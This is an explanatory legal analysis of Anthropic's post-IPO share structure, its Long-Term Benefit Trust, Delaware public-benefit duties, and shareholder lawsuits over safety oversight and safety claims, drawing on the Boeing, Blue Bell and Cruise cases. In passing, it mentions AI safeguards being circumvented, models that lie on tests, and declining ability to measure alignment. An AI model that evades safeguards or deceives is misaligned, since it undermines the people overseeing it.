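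The charter's statement of purpose doesn't mention tests, security or pauses, so a legal claim about safety has to rest on the word "responsible". Anthropic has also changed the wording. In 2021 the stated aim was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in copies of the charter that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware.

### Who votes on what

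Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in all | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
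| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Trust elects four. The founders decide the three general seats without anyone else's votes, and they keep that power even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes follow the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders'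 company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. It has five seats, and four trustees held office at the time of the filing: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the think tank Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

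On paper the Trust has the greatest power over the company. Under ordinary corporate law a majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive or stop a product release, and the Trust can replace four of the seven. But it has to act through those directors. According to the S-1, trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The Trust also weakens its own position when it leaves a seat empty. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had yet to replace him in October, as the pseudonymous loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three Trust directors and three others, and the charter in force let the chief executive break ties.

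The founders cannot remove the Trust's directors with their 50.1%, because those seats are outside the general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees who move to a rival lose their Class E stock. A safety researcher who resigns in protest and joins another developer therefore has no further say.

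Outside investors used to have more power. Under the March 2025 charter, overriding the Trust required approval from holders of either 85% of the voting stock or, together, three-quarters of the founders' shares, half of the earliest preferred investors' shares and three-quarters of later preferred investors' shares. Public stockholders today cannot overrule anyone. According to the S-1, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

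Under Delaware's ordinary rule for amendments, removing the public benefit from Anthropic's charter would take at least a board resolution and a majority of the votes. The founders hold a majority of the votes and elect three directors, so on a full board they would need the support of only one of the Trust's four directors.

### What the directors must balance

Section 365 of Delaware's public benefit corporation statute requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section doesn't assign weights to these interests, so a board can give profit most of the weight as long as it gives the other two some.

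Under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A Claude user or a worried citizen therefore has no claim under it. Directors satisfy their duties to stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

That last test is very easy for directors to pass. It resembles Delaware's test for wasting company money, and in 2006 the state's Supreme Court found no waste in the roughly $130 million that Disney paid its president, Michael Ovitz, when it dismissed him after 14 months. A plaintiff has a better chance of showing that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest.

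Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, but Dario and Daniela Amodei, who sit on the board, can still count as disinterested when they weigh a model's risks against its revenue.

Money damages are also unlikely. Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance stockholder and public interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. A stockholder could still seek a court order declaring that the board had ignored the public and requiring it to decide again. Blocking a release in the meantime would require a preliminary injunction, which Musk failed to get against OpenAI with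 stronger documents than most plaintiffs will have.

Delaware created PBCs in 2013, and there is little case law on the balancing requirement, so both sides would argue mainly from the text. The law has had more effect by permitting directors to consider the public than by requiring them to. Directors who delay a model for safety reasons and lose money can rely on the same protection as directors who rush one out. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that its PBC status gave directors the "legal latitude" to consider the public but did not make them accountable to it.

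### If Anthropic broke its own safety framework

Suppose Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to test every model before release, and then released an untested model. The release wouldn't automatically breach the balancing requirement, because the public benefit in the charter does not refer to the framework. A court would look at what the directors knew and did.

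If the board discussed the missing tests and went ahead because a rival was about to release something similar, the directors would almost certainly win, because their choice was informed and many sensible people at other companies have made the same one. The stockholder would have a much stronger case if the board had approved the release assuming the tests had been done. That decision would be uninformed, and the framework would help show what the directors should have asked about. If managers skipped the tests without telling the board, the court would have no board decision to review, and the stockholder would have to claim failed oversight, as Boeing's stockholders did after two crashes.

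Changing the framework is legally safer for the directors than breaking it. Under version 2.2 of the policy, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. In February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, that process gave the directors a record of deliberation, which helps protect them under section 365. A stockholder would have had to argue that no sensible person could have dropped the commitment, even though the company's stated reason was that its competitors had made no equivalent one.

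Stockholders may get some help from section 366, which requires a PBC to report to them at least every two years. The report must state the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board writes its own standards, so it can choose easy ones. But if it adopted compliance with the safety framework as a standard, a false report would be strong evidence against the board. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers similar material under five headings, the first of which is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, though section 366 would let it report less often and only to stockholders.

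A company could make itself easier to sue by writing compliance with its safety framework into its charter. It could also use the option in section 365 to treat its directors' failure to balance the required interests as disloyalty, which would expose them to damages.

### How much stock it takes to sue

Under Section 367, the plaintiffs in any lawsuit over the balancing requirement must together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million.

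The listing made an enormous difference. In May 2026, when private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Even a co-founder with 240 million shares would have fallen short alone. At the $83 offer price, $2 million buys 24,097 shares:

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$83} \approx 24{,}096.4$$

Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so the minimum is now about one share in 700,000. Plaintiffs can add their holdings together, so 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify, at a cost of $8,300 per person. If the share price halved, perhaps because of an accident involving a model, plaintiffs would need about 48,000 shares in total.

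Anthropic's two most powerful stockholders, the Trust and the founders' company, may not qualify to sue. Each has one special share with no claim on profits, which is far less than 2% of the stock and has no obvious market value. But the founders personally own more than enough Class A stock to qualify, and the Trust can replace directors without going to court.

Most of these claims are derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Besides holding the required stake, plaintiffs must normally have owned stock when the wrong took place, so an activist group generally cannot buy stock after reading about a skipped safety test and then sue over it. Plaintiffs must also ask the board to sue, or explain why asking would be pointless.

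Few stockholders have a reason to go through with it. A plaintiff who won would get a court order whose benefit went mostly to the public, and the order might lower the value of their own shares. Three kinds of holder might sue anyway:

- **Activists.** A foundation could buy $2 million of stock, keep it for years and sell it afterwards, so it would risk a fall in the price and its legal costs rather than the whole sum.
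- **Funds that own a slice of every industry.** A pension fund could lose more from an AI disaster than it would gain from Anthropic's profits. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware judge rejected the argument that Meta's directors had to protect such investors' other holdings. Meta is an ordinary corporation, however, and at a PBC those investors can point to the balancing requirement.
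- **Charities that receive the founders' shares.** Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Rijo reports that two charities have already given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares, but section 367 counts ownership, not votes. Whether a charity would sue its own benefactor is another matter.

The same statute covers OpenAI's PBC, whose shareholders need the full 2% stake to sue before any listing. A buyer of shares who thinks a prospectus misdescribed a company's safety work needs no minimum stake, because the claim is for misleading investors.

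### Who can make the trustees act

The Trust is better placed than any stockholder to hold Anthropic to its commitments. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), trustees can request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. Anthropic must also notify them before taking certain major steps. Loops found that, in the charter before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. So the trustees could learn that Anthropic had skipped a test and replace directors over it without going to court.

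If the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did nothing, hardly anyone could force them to act. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee for neglecting them, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries. The attorney general traditionally enforces charitable trusts, and Delaware has separate rules for purpose trusts like this one. Those rules let the trust's terms name who may enforce it. If nobody named is able and willing, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

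Delaware revised these rules in August 2025, and the changes apply to existing trusts too. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* lets a person ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer if they have an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest". This requirement is close to the "special interest" California requires of people who sue over charities, and it would probably exclude an AI safety group with no particular connection to Anthropic. The trust's terms can override this right, and they can also give a named person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

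Morley and colleagues, who designed the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, say its agreement names two kinds of enforcer, Anthropic itself and any group of stockholders that has held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees choose most of Anthropic's board, which would ordinarily decide whether Anthropic sues them. A stockholder group could in principle complain that the trustees were neglecting safety. But the trustees' duty is to see that Anthropic balances the public benefit with stockholders' returns, and stockholders with billions at stake are more likely to complain about the returns.

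For three years the public had only Anthropic's description of these terms. In May 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had never published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. Loops was still asking for the trust agreement in October 2026. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Trust opaque. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its S-1, as Rijo reports, and this largely answered the complaint about secrecy.

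The other complaint still holds, although the people who can overrule the Trust are now mainly insiders. Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its changing membership supports him. The first trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. None of the four trustees in office at the time of the S-1 came from that field. They may be better at supervising a company worth over a trillion dollars but less likely to notice that a model's evaluations are inadequate.

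### The ice cream precedent

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think arrangements like the Trust can endanger both investors and the mission, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk" after the ice cream maker. Gioino (2026) describes their paper and interviews Fried in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed by contract to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board's members chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. For two decades any disagreements stayed private. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Counter-boycotts followed, and seven US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds.

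In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent board by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls. The board sued in federal court in New York that July. Because it had its own contract rights, it did not face the standing problem that stops most outsiders. The judge refused a preliminary injunction in August because the board had not shown irreparable harm. The parties settled in December on confidential terms, and the licensee kept its rights. The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by silencing it on Gaza. Unilever later removed the brand's chief executive, David Stever, the co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit, and Unilever spun off its whole ice cream business.

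Fried and Reiter argue that the board cost investors a great deal and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, and the directors most worried about safety lost their seats. Fried thinks OpenAI's safety suffered as a result.

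They consider Anthropic's design better, mainly because when they wrote, a supermajority of its investors could terminate the Trust and remove its directors. Fried calls this a kill switch. He expects trustees who know investors can remove them to back off before a confrontation, so they can push the company in a direction but "can't go too far". He concedes that nobody has yet tested the arrangement.

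### How well the argument holds

The estimate of investors' losses is probably too high. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the 2021 announcement, including an 8% fall in the first week. That week Unilever also warned that rising costs would squeeze its profits. In January 2022 its shares dropped again when it tried to buy GSK's consumer health business. Some of the loss was surely due to the boycott dispute, but it is hard to say how much.

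Whether the board defeated its own purpose also depends on what would have happened without a board. Unilever wanted to keep selling in Israel and would presumably have renewed the licence. The board's intervention was a setback because it made the licence permanent, but it did not cause the sales. Outsiders don't know what the board got Unilever to do, or not to do, during the 20 quiet years.

Gioino counts only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and the count depends on a narrow definition. A foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk with about three-quarters of the votes but little more than a quarter of the capital, and the company has done well for investors over decades. Fried could fairly answer that the foundation loses money if the company does badly, whereas Anthropic's trustees deliberately have no such stake.

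Anthropic justifies the Trust by arguing that customers and suppliers can protect themselves through price and contract terms, but members of the public who might be harmed by a dangerous model have no contract with the company. Ordinarily, only stockholders can hold directors to account by electing, removing or suing them. In 2023 Anthropic described the Trust as in effect "a different kind of stockholder", one that could reward directors for testing models carefully when being first to market would be more profitable. Anthropic did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday business, and it called the arrangement an experiment.

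Ben & Jerry's independent board could object and go to court, but it could not replace Unilever's directors. Anthropic's Trust elects most of the company's board, so it is much less likely to need a court. The Trust's weakness is closer to that of OpenAI's old board, which had full legal authority but lost to its own staff. Anthropic's Class E stock gives employees a formal part in some of these decisions, so they might be able to settle a conflict by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign. That formal role could also help the founders and staff defeat the trustees together.

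Fried relied on investors to restrain the trustees with the kill switch, but if Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the listing has given control of it to the founders and employees. That should reassure people who feared that Wall Street would abolish the Trust to raise profits, but less so those who hope the Trust will hold the founders to their promises, because the trustees would be acting against the people best able to overrule them.

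## Boeing investors' lawsuits over safety oversight and safety claims

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one into the Java Sea in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

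Boeing's investors brought two kinds of lawsuit. Stockholders filed a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, accusing the directors of failing to oversee the safety of its planes. People who had bought Boeing shares also filed a securities fraud class action, saying the company had misled them about the MAX. Neither suit depended on a binding safety promise, so investors in an AI company could try both.

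An oversight suit fits a case that Anthropic's public benefit charter covers poorly, where managers skip a safety test and never tell the board. It doesn't rely on the balancing requirement, so the minimum stake for charter suits doesn't apply and a shareholder with one share can sue.

### What directors must do to find out about danger

Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen approved a settlement of the stockholders' suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they learn of such problems. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Delaware's highest court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they made no effort to set up a system for reporting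 risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it.

Either way, the plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. That is hard to prove, but bad faith counts as disloyalty, so the company's charter cannot excuse the directors from paying damages.

Few plaintiffs got far until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made almost nothing but ice cream, and in 2015 listeria bacteria in some of it killed three customers. A lower court dismissed a stockholder's suit because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside auditors and regular government inspections.

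The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. The stockholder had used his right to inspect company records, and the court relied largely on what was missing from them. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received warnings before the deaths, but the minutes contained no sign that they had told the board. The court said compliance with government rules showed only what managers were doing. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker, and the board had to make an effort to stay informed about it.

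A board normally controls the company's lawsuits, so the court also had to decide whether Blue Bell's board could fairly judge a claim against its chief executive, Paul Kruse. The answer depended on one director, who had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years. Kruse's family had led a drive that raised $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after the director. The court doubted that he could be impartial about the Kruses. An Anthropic stockholder would find that kind of bias harder to show, because trustees with no financial stake elect four of the seven directors. The stockholder would instead have to show that most of the directors probably faced liability themselves.

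In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that Boeing's stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board didn't regularly discuss it or require management to report on it. After the first crash, which Zurn considered a clear warning, the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. One director later told the press that the board had met quickly after that crash and considered grounding the MAX, but according to the complaint, it had done neither. Zurn took such claims as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

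The case settled for $237.5 million, which was very large for a suit of this kind but little more than 1% of Boeing's losses. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The company also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' safety concerns and to add a director with experience in aviation safety. No director admitted wrongdoing.

### Why oversight suits usually fail

Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. Most companies still win such cases. As the court in the Blue Bell case explained, plaintiffs usually lose because they must concede that the board had some system, such as a relevant committee or regular reports. The quality of the system hardly matters. General Motors' directors won dismissal of a suit over faulty ignition switches that had killed customers, because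 the plaintiffs were in effect arguing that the board should have had a better reporting system.

A leading AI developer would probably pass this part of the test. OpenAI has a safety and security committee, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its scaling policy. Stockholders would therefore need evidence that directors had ignored a warning.

An oversight claim is also much weaker if the company broke only its own policy. Directors may take business risks, even foolish ones, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. Its directors had heard little about cybersecurity in the previous two years. A Delaware judge dismissed the oversight suit in 2022, partly because the stockholders could not point to any law that the directors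 had let SolarWinds break.

Facebook's directors were in a worse position because stockholders accused them of knowingly letting the company violate a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order on user privacy. That suit went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day for $190 million.

Until 2026, an AI company that skipped a test required by its safety framework was in roughly the same position as SolarWinds. California's SB 53 put the largest developers in a position closer to Facebook's by making it a violation of state law to break their published frameworks. Directors of those companies who knew that managers were skipping promised tests could no longer call it a business decision.

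A new Connecticut law may be more useful to stockholders. It requires large frontier developers to send their directors a quarterly summary of employees' internal reports of catastrophic risk, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). The summaries make it hard for stockholders to argue that the board had no reporting system, but directors who received three summaries about the same missing test and did nothing would have trouble claiming that they didn't know about it.

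Stockholders also need to obtain such documents. Boeing produced more than 600,000 pages before the plaintiffs filed their main complaint. In 2025, Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records, mostly to formal materials such as minutes and board presentations. Those would include a quarterly summary, but seldom the emails in which managers discussed skipping a test.

A successful oversight suit recovers only what the company has lost. If an untested model does no damage, the company's only loss may be a fine of up to $1 million. Boeing's directors faced a serious claim because two planes had crashed.

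### What counts as securities fraud

SolarWinds' investors did better suing over the company's security claims than over its oversight. The company had posted a statement on its website describing its password rules and access controls, which investors said were largely fictional. In 2022 a federal judge in Texas let that lawsuit proceed, and SolarWinds settled for $26 million. An AI company's safety framework is similar in that the company posts it mainly for customers and the public, but investors can read it too.

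The main federal ban on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, requires a private plaintiff to show five things:

1. **A false or misleading statement of fact.** Silence is normally not enough, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, but a half-truth is. "We test every model before release" is a statement about present practice, which would be false if the company had skipped one. "We will test every model" is a promise, and is false only if the company didn't mean it.
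2. **Materiality.** A reasonable investor would probably have considered the fact important, given everything else that was public.
3. **Intent.** The speaker knew that the statement was false or was reckless about it. The complaint must make this at least as plausible as an innocent explanation, before the plaintiff can demand internal documents.
4. **Reliance.** For widely traded shares, courts presume that the price reflects public statements. Investors who have never heard of a safety framework can therefore sue over what is in it.
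5. **A loss caused by the truth emerging.** The share price must have fallen because the market learned what the statement had concealed.

Boeing's investors could easily show a loss, because its shares fell about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash. A skipped AI safety test might not lower a company's share price, because it could go undiscovered, or investors might not mind or might even welcome the earlier release. Securities law protects the public from a dangerous model only to the extent that the danger affects the share price.

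Investors in a private company can also sue for fraud, but they don't get the presumption of reliance and must show that they acted on the statement themselves. That is one reason Anthropic's listing matters here. Its scaling policy was already widely read before November 2026, but its shares had no public market until then.

### What Boeing told its investors

About a month after the first crash, Boeing issued a press release that used selected facts from an Indonesian government report to point to pilot error and poor maintenance. The release also called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already concluded that MCAS was a safety issue, and engineers were redesigning it. After the second crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through when regulators certified the plane, although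 he had seen documents suggesting otherwise.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, settled with Boeing and Muilenburg in September 2022. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC set up a fund to pass money to investors. The SEC had charged them under provisions that require proof only of negligence, and private investors generally cannot sue under those provisions.

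The investors' own class action, which began in April 2019, required proof of intent. In August 2022 John Tharp, a federal judge in Chicago, dismissed part of it and let the rest proceed against Boeing and Muilenburg. In 2025 the two sides were still arguing over whether the investors could sue as a class. The lawyers still had a reason to continue that a campaigner for aircraft safety would not, because investors had lost billions and the lawyers would get a share of whatever was recovered.

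### When a safety statement is specific enough

Much of what companies say about safety is puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional for a court to treat as factual claims. Two cases from other industries help show where puffery ends.

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first, and had published accident rates that compared well with the industry's. Investors alleged that the rates were false. Inspectors had issued more than 500 citations and orders to the mine in 2009. Massey argued that its safety statements were puffery, but it had backed them with figures, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2012. The company that bought Massey later settled for $265 million.

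The insurer Cigna had said in its annual reports that it had policies and procedures to comply with the rules on Medicare, the US health programme for older people, and its code of ethics praised integrity. In 2016 the government barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious violations, and its share price fell. Investors sued, but a federal appeals court dismissed the suit, *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), as an attempt to "recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". The court held that no reasonable investor would have relied on such generic language, especially when Cigna had also said that the rules were complicated and changing.

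The same appeals court had ruled for investors in a 2014 case against the Chinese solar manufacturer JinkoSolar. JinkoSolar's prospectus described its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams, but did not disclose that the company was already failing to prevent pollution. Under that ruling, a company that describes how its safeguards work must also disclose a serious breakdown in them.

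The Massey case also shows how much the burden of proof matters. In 2015, after investors had collected their settlement, a jury convicted the company's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of securities fraud and of making false statements.

The case closest to AI concerns self-driving cars. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact. Its executives had also described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4" autonomy. As Pao and colleagues recount, a federal judge in Michigan held in March 2025 that investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. The judge let investors sue over "Level 4" because an engineering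 standard defines the term. He also found that Cruise's account of the accident differed enough from what it had to tell regulators to suggest both falsity and intent.

AI safety frameworks contain many terms like "Level 4". If OpenAI told investors that a model was below "High" capability in cybersecurity, investors could check the claim against OpenAI's own definition. New York's law will also require regular confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. If investors obtained these summaries in a lawsuit, they could compare them with the company's public remarks.

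But this also gives companies a reason to be vague. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise AI companies to watch for words like "all" and "every" in statements to investors and to prefer non-technical language. A lawyer following that advice would remove "every" from "We will test every model before release", and would probably remove the whole sentence.

### Sorting the sentences

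The table below applies these distinctions to Anthropic's prospectus and two safety frameworks. The sentences from the prospectus come from its cover page and from passages quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

| Statement | Kind | What an investor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
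| Prospectus: safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Fact, then forecast | The breaches were much worse than the sentence implies |
| Prospectus: the most capable models have shown abilities that could help people make weapons | Fact | Anthropic's tests had found something materially different |
| Prospectus: "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector" of the economy | Opinion about the future | Anthropic did not believe it, or hid facts that undercut it |
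| Prospectus: Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" | Forecast | It had already declined |
| Prospectus: Anthropic's legal form is consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility | Puffery | Hardly anything would be enough |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 2.2: a commitment not to deploy models capable of catastrophe without safeguards | Promise | Anthropic did not intend to keep it when it made it |
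| xAI's framework: no release of a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test | Promise with a measurable limit | xAI told investors that it followed the framework when it did not |

Statements of opinion are harder to challenge in court than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share offering isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. It would be risky for a company to say "We believe our safeguards are adequate" if its own testers had just reported that they weren't.

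Some sentences don't fit into one kind. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says its Long-Term Benefit Trust is "intended to operate as" an independent body of trustees with expertise in several fields, including AI safety. None of the four trustees at the time came from AI safety. An investor could argue that the sentence implies otherwise. Anthropic could reply that "intended" describes an aim and that anyone could look up the trustees' careers. Anthropic would probably win, and the point seems very unlikely to lower its share price anyway.

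### Stricter rules for a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule than Rule 10b-5. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, had a material error when it took effect or left out something it had to include. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, so buyers don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. They usually don't have to show that they read the document either.

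Damages are the price the buyer paid, capped at the offer price, minus the price when the buyer sues. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 and sued when they were worth $50 could claim $33 a share. Anthropic could reduce that by proving that something other than the error caused the fall.

Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they made a reasonable investigation. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among Anthropic's underwriters. Before an offering, underwriters have the access and the financial incentive to ask whether a company runs the tests it describes, and they can refuse to go ahead if the answers are poor.

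Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of Anthropic's S-1, reports that the filing contains nine risk factors about safety and cites the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. So the voluntary policy now appears in a document that Anthropic is liable for. If the prospectus misdescribed how the policy worked in November 2026, buyers could have a claim without showing that anyone lied.

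But section 11 applies only to the prospectus as it stood when it took effect, so Anthropic could abandon a safeguard in 2027 without making the prospectus false. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of quietly dropping several earlier commitments from the policy, including some protections against insider threats. Such a change would matter under section 11 only if the prospectus still described the old policy. Buyers must also sue within a year of discovering the error and within three years of the offering. And they must be able to trace their shares to the offering, which becomes difficult once shares held by employees and early investors reach the market.

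### What 69,800 words of warnings do

Anthropic gave its investors an unusual number of warnings. They take up about 30% of its IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). They include catastrophic or existential risks to humanity and the possibility that no insurer could cover a disaster.

The warnings protect the company in two ways. Courts generally won't treat a forecast as misleading if specific warnings accompanied it. (Congress added another protection for forecasts in 1995, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings.) The warnings also make it harder to prove that an accident revealed anything new. If investors lose money after a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, they will have to explain what the prospectus concealed, since it named the danger.

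A warning that something might happen can mislead if it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Anthropic seems to have drafted its warnings with this in mind, since it says people have already got around its safeguards. It is more open to challenge on measuring alignment, where it says only that the ability to do so "may" decline. If employees had already reported a serious decline by November, that word could be misleading.

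Critics think Anthropic still said too little. Mowshowitz finds that the filing plays down the danger. It mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, as concerns that "have been raised" inside and outside Anthropic. Nolan notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is much starker than the prospectus. The difference would probably not support a lawsuit, because Amodei had stated his estimate publicly and investors could take it into account.

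The warnings could hurt Anthropic more in an oversight suit. Blue Bell's directors could at least say that food safety was a matter for managers, but Anthropic's directors had to sign off on a filing that describes its models as potentially catastrophic, so they could hardly deny that model safety was mission critical. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

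### Suits so far, and the courts that would hear them

Investors often sue over AI, but seldom over its safety. Pao and colleagues cite Cornerstone Research's count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023. Many such suits accuse companies of exaggerating what their AI could do or earn. Besides the Cruise case, the closest to a safety suit was one by Tesla investors, who said the company had overstated the safety of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2024.

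No investor appears to have sued a listed developer over its published safety framework. Until Anthropic's listing, the companies that talked most about safety were private. At Google and Microsoft, AI models are one business among several, so a broken testing promise is less likely to move the share price.

A company can also try to keep such suits out of court. For decades the SEC discouraged companies from going public with terms that forced investors into private arbitration, but it dropped its objection in September 2025. Arbitration clauses usually rule out class actions, and very few people would pay a lawyer to pursue a $3,300 loss on 100 shares on their own. Arbitration hearings are also private, so documents showing what a company knew about its models might never become public.

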